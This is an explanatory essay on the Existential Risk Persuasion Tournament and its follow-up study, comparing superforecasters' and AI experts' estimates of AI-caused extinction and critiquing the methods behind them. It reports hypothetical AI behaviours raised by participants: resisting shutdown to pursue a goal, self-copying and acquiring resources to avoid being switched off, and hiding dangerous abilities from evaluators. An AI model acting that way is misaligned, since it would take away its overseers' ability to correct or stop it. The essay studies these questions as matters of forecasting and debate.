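# Does the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show that AI extinction risk is overhyped?

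## What the tournament asked and what its participants answered

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people estimated how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe or go extinct by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The questions covered artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. About half the participants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or roughly 1 in 260. The median estimate among the tournament's AI experts was 3%, or about 1 in 33.

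Some people cite the lower number as evidence that warnings about AI are exaggerated, and critics reply that the tournament cannot support that conclusion. Much of the argument depends on details that the two percentages don't show, such as whom FRI asked and what it paid them for.

### Superforecasters and the problem of 2100

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The word "superforecaster" comes from Tetlock's earlier work. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which rival teams answered 100 to 150 questions a year about world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Each year it named its most accurate volunteers superforecasters.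 *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, defines them as the top 2%, while *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) says the top 1%. The questions were like "who will win this foreign election?" or "what will gold cost?", and most resolved within two years.

The project measured accuracy on these questions with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Luck tends to matter less over a few hundred questions. The Brier score is also a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

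Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for a question about 2100. Most of the participants will be dead by then, a promise of ten dollars in 2100 would motivate few people, and if humanity has gone extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts. A few months before the XPT began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed combining short-run questions, which could be scored against outcomes, with long-run questions on which forecasters would earn money for predicting one another's answers.

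### Who took part and what they did

Before the XPT, the best-known figures on existential risk came from one philosopher, Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century at 10% in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock wanted comparable numbers from many people answering identical questions. According to Karger's account in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the team spent about six months on definitions, some of which were three pages long. They defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 humans being left.

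To find experts, FRI wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and FRI's staff reviewed their records to decide who counted as an expert and in which field. They accepted more AI specialists than climate specialists because more questions concerned AI. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, since the participants were people willing to give four months to the project and were not drawn at random from a list of AI researchers.

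FRI has published two versions of the split between superforecasters and experts, 89 to 80 and 80 to 89. The write-up of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and FRI gives the second, but it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The tournament must therefore have had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including about 30 experts on AI.

The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about catastrophe and extinction, and each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes four stages. In the first, participants forecast alone. In the second, they joined a team made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields, discussed the questions online and could revise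 their forecasts. In the third, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument and revision. In the fourth, every team saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning, and its members could revise their answers again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

At each stage FRI also asked participants to explain their forecasts in writing, and the tournament produced more than five million words of these rationales. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. This was the "persuasion" in the tournament's name, and it moved the headline figures only modestly. Between the first and last stages, the AI experts' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

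### Paying for answers that nobody can check

FRI put money in escrow for the short-run questions and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. It used reciprocal scoring, the method from the 2022 proposal, for the long-run questions.

Suppose two teams of able forecasters, A and B, both estimate how likely some disaster is by 2050, and the teams cannot talk to each other. Each member of team A earns money according to how close her answer is to team B's median. One member studies the evidence and concludes that the chance is about 2%. She has no special reason to think that careful people on team B will read the same evidence differently, so she also submits 2% as her best guess at their median. Team B's median turns out to be 2.5%, so she has missed by half a percentage point, while a teammate who wrote 10% without thinking has missed by 7.5 points. Both learn this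 within days. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the logic through the idea of a Schelling point, an answer on which people converge without communicating. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, they will naturally converge on the accurate answer.

The method stops working if the same forecaster has good private grounds for believing 10% but expects team B to overlook them, because her best-scoring answer is still about 2%. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what thoughtful forecasters will say, so its results are only as accurate as those forecasters. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this. They call such measures a "silver standard" and want trust in them to depend on how well they predict things that can be checked.

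There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts on short-run questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) found that forecasters randomly assigned to the method were as accurate as forecasters rewarded for matching real events. Karger later described a comparison among 1,500 members of the public. A third gave their opinions without pay, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one.

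That last finding matters for reading the XPT because participants weren't paid for the answers behind its published headline numbers. On each long-run risk question, a participant gave three figures: their own belief, and their predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would say. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that only the two predictions earned money. FRI has described its long-run forecasts as "incentivized", which is true of the predictions about other people but at best indirectly true of the headline figures of 0.38% and 3%. Participants may well have answered honestly anyway, since they had no obvious reason not to.

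In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people), the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

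The superforecasters outscored the experts only at predicting what other superforecasters would say, and the two groups did equally well at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored higher because they know how the others think. Their higher score therefore doesn't show that the people less worried about extinction are better forecasters.

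### The answers

Hadshar gives these medians for AI from the end of the tournament. The median is the middle answer, so half of each group gave a higher figure. FRI prefers it to the average.

| Question | Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
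| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The relative gap between the groups is much wider for earlier dates. The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. It is 37 times as high for 2050 and 200 times as high for 2030, although both figures for 2030 are tiny. So part of the disagreement is about how soon the danger could arrive.

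These figures are often confused with another pair. The Forecasting Research Institute (2023), in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reported that the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Those figures cover extinction from any cause, and the 6% comes from all the experts in the tournament, including those who study pandemics or nuclear war. The AI experts' estimate for AI is 3%. The two pairs are easy to confuse because the AI experts' estimate for AI was also 6% before the discussions. In the 2024 interview, Karger himself gave the correct AI results but later gave them as 6% and 1%.

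The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction looks less dismissive next to their figures for other risks. They put extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI, and extinction through natural causes such as asteroids at 0.0043%. AI was the most likely cause of extinction on their list, though for catastrophe they ranked nuclear weapons higher, at 4% against 2.13% for AI. The experts agreed with them almost exactly on natural causes, where there is a historical record to work from. That counts against the idea that experts in the XPT simply exaggerated every small probability.

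### Why they answered as they did

Each team summarised its members' arguments in a joint rationale, which FRI's analysts then condensed. These summaries show which considerations participants raised, but not how much each one affected their probability estimates.

The first disagreement was over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. Forecasters with low estimates doubted that the methods of 2022, which improved results mainly through larger models and more training data, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do nearly all human cognitive work. Several teams thought AGI would require at least one further breakthrough. They also pointed to many past predictions that AGI was imminent, all of which had failed. One team expected hackers, criminals and hostile states to slow AI by attacking it. Forecasters with high estimates replied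 that recent progress had been faster than predicted. One listed four systems of 2022 and argued that most researchers ten years earlier would have thought such abilities very unlikely by that date.

The groups disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about how it would change the world. The median AI expert expected an "advanced" AI system, which FRI defined by a list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one in 2060. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that global economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

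The most common argument for a low extinction figure seems to have been that killing everyone would be very difficult. The tournament's definition strengthened this argument, because 5,000 survivors anywhere would mean that humanity had not gone extinct. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to peoples with no outside contact. Another argued that a hostile AI would have no more reason to hunt down such groups than people have to hunt down raccoons. A third listed the armed powers that would fight back while the AI was still trying to get hold of mines and chip factories. Other forecasters replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, self-replicating nanomachines or technologies that nobody has thought of yet. Some argued that an AI might cause extinction without hunting anyone, by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere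 to stop metal from corroding or by cooling the planet to suit its computers.

The survivors argument explains why both groups rated extinction as much less likely than catastrophe, but it explains less of the difference between the groups. The superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 is 18% of their median for AI catastrophe, and the AI experts' is 25%. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it suggests that the groups held fairly similar views on how often an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction and differed much more on how likely a catastrophe was.

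The sceptics saw little motive for an AI to cause human extinction. They argued that a vastly superior machine might regard humans as ants, or as a useful resource, and that space holds far more matter and energy than Earth. Others described motives that need no malice. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not then reach the goal, and one whose goal is to get ever more of something may use up what humans need to live. This is the problem of misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended. More hopeful participants thought that AI safety was a growing field and that AI systems could help to check other systems. More worried participants replied that safety research was falling behind. One of them cited a 2022 forecasting contest in which people had underestimated progress on most AI tests but overestimated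 it on the only one related to safety. Some also feared that AI might improve itself so quickly that humanity would get only a few attempts at making it safe.

The remaining arguments were about how people would behave. Forecasters with low estimates often assumed that humans would keep control of anything dangerous. Governments would regulate once they saw a threat, a person would always stay in the loop, and no one would let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, since its speed would add risk and bring no benefit. Forecasters with high estimates assumed that people would give up control for convenience. They expected companies and households to hand over one system after another because AI ran it more cheaply, and argued that armed forces already wanted faster decisions than humans can make. Several of these claims are predictions about politics and institutions, and AI experts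 don't obviously know more about those than superforecasters do.

### If AGI arrives by 2070

A forecast of extinction from AI combines a judgement about whether very powerful AI will exist with one about what happens if it does. The tournament did not separate the two, but FRI partly did so in a later survey, which asked participants for the chance of extinction if AGI has arrived by 2070. In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world on a comparable scale.

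Seventy-eight superforecasters and a little over twenty AI experts answered the follow-up survey. In the tournament, these superforecasters had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and the experts had put it at 2%. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters raised their forecast to 1% and the experts raised theirs to 6%. Under the same assumption, the forecasts for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' forecast was thus about nine times the superforecasters' in the tournament, six times with AGI assumed, and a little over twice with the later date. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the survey did not repeat the tournament's definition of extinction and included few experts. Still, a good part of the gap between the groups seems to come from the superforecasters' doubt that AGI would arrive soon.

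In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. The median date for "advanced" AI was 2060, but that earlier question asked about a list of abilities, while this one asked about an economy in which machines can replace human workers altogether. The 0.38% estimate therefore depends partly on the superforecasters' view of timelines. A reader who thinks AGI before 2070 is close to certain, but otherwise trusts the superforecasters, should start from something like 1%. That reader might go higher if AGI seems likely well before 2070, since there would be more years before 2100 in which things could go wrong.

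### Where they would send money and people

FRI also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide resources among the various risks. In separate questions, they allocated an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk and the time of 100 new researchers. In a third, they distributed $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

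Both groups gave AI the largest single share on all three questions in both surveys, except when the superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament. They then gave the largest share to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought nuclear weapons warranted more money in total but AI was the more neglected of the two in 2022. This fits the wording, since the first two questions are about the next dollar and the next researcher, while the third is about dividing a whole budget from scratch. If so, the superforecasters thought that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone this century, but that the world was spending too little to prevent this.

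## Does a low forecast show that the risk is overhyped?

Early press coverage of the XPT focused on the gap between superforecasters and experts. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (10 July 2023) called superforecasters "more optimistic about the future than AI experts" in its subheading. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* repeated the magazine's figures. "More optimistic" fairly describes the result, but it leaves open which group is right.

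The blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) favors superforecasters over domain experts because they "have a better track record", but it still concludes from the tournament that hostile AI deserves real worry and is among the most serious threats.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made a much fuller sceptical case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They thought the XPT was the best exercise of its kind so far, but advised governments not to rely on its estimates. They wrote that if people must give weight to one set of numbers, it should be the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that subject experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. However, they suspected that even the superforecasters' estimates were far too high.

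Some recent estimates are much higher than this low figure. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure of 25%.

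These people are not all forecasting the same thing. Amodei's 25% is the chance that AI goes very badly, which covers more than extinction, and Christiano was talking about losing control. Hubinger gave a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. The superforecasters gave 0.03% for 2050, so his probability is over 300 times higher for a shorter period. The ratio is only 26 if his forecast is compared with their 0.38% for 2100, which covers a much longer period. He also had four more years of evidence than they did.

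### What "overhyped" can mean

Someone who calls AI risk overhyped may mean that extinction is less likely than these well-known figures suggest. The XPT bears directly on that claim if superforecasters are reliable on such questions.

People who call the risk overhyped may also mean that it deserves little attention. The tournament doesn't support this, since the superforecasters gave AI the largest share of any extra money and researchers. A 0.38% chance of losing about eight billion people equals, in expected deaths, the certain loss of about 30 million. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of arithmetic. They say that even a 1% risk would have drastic implications for policy with billions of lives at stake, so they attack the basis of the estimates rather than rely on their being small. Harford worries that people who are busy with AI may stop watching nuclear weapons, pandemics or the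 climate.

People also use "overhyped" to mean that AI is weaker than its makers claim. A forecast of extinction by 2100 is a poor test of that, because someone can expect extremely capable AI and still think the risk of extinction is tiny. People can also check what AI can do long before 2100.

The rest of the dispute is about probability. The sceptics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superforecasters have a better forecasting record than subject experts.
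2. They spent months studying the experts' reasons for worry.
3. At the end, their median for AI extinction was still about 0.4%.
4. So the higher figures are inflated.

Nobody disputes the 0.4% figure, but the argument also depends on both of the claims before it and on superforecasters' skill extending to events like this one. Karger warns against assuming that the truth must match one group's answer or lie between the two. Rodriguez and Harris report him saying that both groups could be too high or too low.

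### Do superforecasters have the better record?

The claim that superforecasters beat experts rests largely on the IARPA tournament, where the comparison may have been unfair. The Good Judgment Project used a purpose-built algorithm to combine its volunteers' forecasts. The intelligence analysts used a thinly traded prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the group's forecast. When the volunteers' forecasts also came from a prediction market, the two groups did about equally well.

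How forecasts are combined can make a big difference to their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of XPT participants' short-run forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. Some of the superforecasters' lead over the analysts may therefore come from the algorithm used to combine their forecasts. Superforecasters did earn their title as individuals, by beating thousands of others, but the others were mostly fellow volunteers. Karger says the project showed that ordinary people could be "as accurate or maybe more accurate than experts in some domains". That is a good reason to take superforecasters seriously, but a rather weak one for dismissing experts on a fast-moving technical subject.

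Narayanan and Kapoor raise an objection that would hold even if the record were flawless. Suppose that forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. F is clearly better, but if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, F's expected Brier score is better by at most 0.0001. Over all questions, F's average lead is less than a millionth of a point, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3.

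They calculate that one would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing that F is better. With the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, one would need about a hundred million. They assume that F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and on a rough calculation 100,000 questions might be enough. At the Good Judgment Project's pace of up to 150 questions a year, that would still take more than six centuries.

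So an excellent record of forecasting elections and gold prices is little evidence that someone can tell a 0.4% risk from a 0.004% one. Karger agrees that there is very little research on this. He hopes to learn more by testing people on rare events whose frequency researchers know, such as deaths from lightning.

If this objection is right and forecasters can overstate small risks for years without anyone noticing, the true risk may well be below 0.38%, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. But sceptics can then no longer cite the superforecasters' record as a reason to believe the risk is that low. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the forecasts might be too low, arguing that people who want governments to restrict AI must justify their numbers. But who bears the burden of proof is not evidence about the size of the risk.

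### A forecast that nobody can score

Harford's objection is simpler. Tetlock made vague predictions testable by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, but if everyone dies, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Waiting hardly helps if people survive, either. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, a forecast of 3% would get a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% would get about 0.00001. A perfect score is 0, so both forecasters would look superb. Hubinger's 10% has the same problem, so the objection gives no reason to prefer the lower number.

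Harford describes an attempt to get around this problem that involves Tetlock. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI systems to forecast disasters of many sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe the smaller disasters and may learn from them about the larger ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal doubts that people can learn about larger AI disasters by counting deaths. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe present systems, but the worry is about future ones.

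FRI's own answer was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked in some settings, such as forecasts about Covid-19 policies. But it relies on forecasters getting closer to the truth by working harder, and having no easier way to predict each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more work helps much when there is so little evidence to find. Anyone who enters a second tournament can also start from the medians of the first, which is easier. The worry that the method rewards people for knowing what their peers think matters less here, since FRI paid nobody for the beliefs behind the 0.38%.

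Some forecasters think estimates like these are still worth having. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor by defending the use of probabilities for rare and unique events in policy. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) says expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

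### One in 50, or one in 30 million

In a side study, FRI asked several hundred members of the public the same questions about extinction. Their median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from all causes, which fell between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked again, this time for odds instead of percentages. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, and the median for all causes fell to 1 in 15 million.

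The study changed both the examples and the format at once, so it cannot show which mattered more. Part of the drop may not reflect careful thought about probability. When FRI removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small.

Reference points can also improve an estimate, and they don't always lower it. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000.

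By September 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If the odds format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI listed better methods of asking about low probabilities among its aims for future work.

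The finding most weakens the case of anyone who cites the experts' 3% as though it were a measurement, because it suggests that people who are about equally worried can give very different numbers. It also weakens the case of sceptics who treat 0.38% as a measurement. Sceptics can honestly use the finding only to say that all the percentages may be too high, and nobody yet knows whether that is true of people with forecasting experience.

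Before they answered, participants also saw seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. This may have raised their answers. The issue came up when the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two reviews of the XPT report in summer 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The reviewers' firmest criticisms seem to have been statistical. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison that the Unjournal had Claude write, reports their objections that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that the methods of combining forecasts were inappropriate, and that FRI had neither carried out statistical inference nor estimated how much the answers depended on one another. The reviews also criticised a lack of training for participants. According to the same comparison, the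 2025 journal version kept FRI's medians and intervals.

For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters' 95% interval describes how much their median might change with a different set of similar people. The top of the interval was only about twice the bottom, which makes the forecast look precise, but the interval leaves out how unsure each forecaster was and cannot allow for all of them being wrong together.

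### Who the experts were

An obvious weakness of the expert sample is self-selection. About 42% of the tournament's experts, across all fields, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it see AI as a leading threat to humanity. People who already fear extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it, and probably more likely to join a four-month tournament about it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who think the same.

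A more ordinary group of AI researchers might well have given a figure below 3%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. It is hard to say which group's answers this makes less reliable. The worried experts may have read more because they were already worried, and the others may be dismissing arguments they have never come across.

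Karger thinks selection could have worked in the other direction too. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters also told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, which suggests the superforecasters who did join were more worried than usual. He is also reassured that the experts' answers resemble those in earlier surveys. This is only mildly reassuring, since worried people may also be more willing to answer those surveys.

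On balance the sampling problem helps the sceptics, because it weakens the AI experts' median of 3% but not the superforecasters' 0.38%. But it also means the gap could reflect beliefs the two communities already held, rather than one group correcting the other's mistakes. The groups also overlapped more than their medians suggest. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more.

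### How much of the experts' case the superforecasters heard

Of the 89 superforecasters, 72 completed all four stages, but only 39 of the 80 experts did. The dropout rate was 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, and by the end superforecasters outnumbered all types of experts combined by almost two to one.

Karger thinks this is a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the final medians, since the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. He is probably right about the medians. FRI also kept forecasts from people who left early, which is why 88 superforecasters appear in the AI results. But the sceptics' argument depends on the superforecasters having properly considered the experts' case, and half of the people who were supposed to make that case left before the tournament ended.

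Participants who commented on FRI's announcement described a slow and tiring process. One spent about 90 minutes on one early pandemic forecast, and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and many of their notes looked hasty. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls, and couldn't remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread.

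Karger read the discussions as they happened. He told Rodriguez that some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some, an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and they would get no further. Karger defends the XPT by saying that it still got more engagement from its participants than any earlier study of these risks, and that a critic can always ask for more hours. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the superforecasters had understood the case for worry and found it unconvincing.

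The superforecasters' median was 0.5% in the first stage, before anyone had argued with them. They mostly brought the low figure with them to the tournament, and months of discussion tested it less than the sceptics' argument assumes. In the 2025 version of the paper, Karger and his co-authors conceded that it may have been a mistake not to keep forecasters anonymous after that stage, since people find it easier to change their minds in private. Karger would now also ask fewer questions and give people more help finding the source of a disagreement. FRI tried something closer to this in its next study, which was only about AI.

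## Why the two sides did not persuade each other: the follow-up study

In April and May 2023, before the XPT results were public, FRI gave 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (FRI, March 2024) and in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, December 2025).

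### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had taken part in the XPT, had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well. FRI expected each of them to give a probability above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study.

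Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. Matthews (2024) summed this up in Vox as "extinction or, at best, hell on earth".

The sceptics read essays arguing for concern about AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

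By the end of the study, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes overstate how much the participants persuaded each other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited governments and the public for starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

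The XPT had ended in a similar stalemate, and such stalemates also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had worked with their opponents in this way, found that about 34% reported some change of belief on either side, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Did they understand each other?

Some readers of the XPT, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. If so, better discussion should have brought the two groups' views closer together.

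To check whether each side understood the other, FRI asked all participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two sides' answers matched fairly well. Concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong, that killing everyone was hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain why concerned participants thought that misalignment was hard to prevent and that competition might make companies careless.

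Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the misunderstanding theory in the body of their report and "strong evidence" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because FRI's own staff judged how well the summaries matched and never asked participants directly whether the other side had understood them. Some participants said unprompted that it hadn't. Someone can also repeat an argument accurately without having thought hard about whether it is true. Still, it is now hard to argue that these sceptics gave low estimates because they hadn't heard the case for high ones.

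### How to measure a crux

Perhaps the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. FRI looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's views of the risk by 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of another four.

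Suppose a concerned participant puts existential catastrophe at 25%. She thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and if it did happen she would lower her forecast to 6.2%. Her forecast if it doesn't happen must then be 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 comes to 25. To measure how far each answer would move her, FRI uses a standard formula for the distance between an old forecast q and a new forecast p:

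D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With base-10 logarithms, the drop to 6.2% is worth about 0.054 and the rise to 29.7% about 0.0025. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.013, the question's "value of information" to her. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would occur would be worth 0.244, so the question gives her about 5% of that. FRI chose logarithms because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

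That example was among the most informative questions. When FRI took each person's most informative question, the median value was 5.3% of the oracle's for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

Much of what people argue about in public hardly mattered to either group's forecasts. Learning whether American economic growth would speed up, or whether a law would require tests of AI models before release, had no value to the median person in either group for estimating the risk. Striking feats by AI also mattered little. The sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030 than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10%, but neither group expected the answer to change their estimate of the risk much. A yes would leave the median sceptic at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, and a no would leave them at 0.10% and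 about 24%.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to one side without helping to settle the argument, so FRI also calculated how far each answer would narrow or widen the gap between every possible pair of opponents. The best question by this measure was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

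Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants they call Yael and Blake. Yael, who was concerned, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If an evaluator found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If no evaluator did, Yael would come down to 19.4%, Blake would hardly move, and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance that an evaluator would find the abilities, so learning the answer would bring them about one point closer on average, or roughly 5% of the gap.

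So this crux matters mainly because concerned participants would worry less if nothing were found. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate about tenfold, but only to 1% (an appendix to the report gives 0.25%). The concerned participants didn't all agree that a positive finding would be bad news. One would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system would hide such abilities and that one that openly displayed them was probably aligned.

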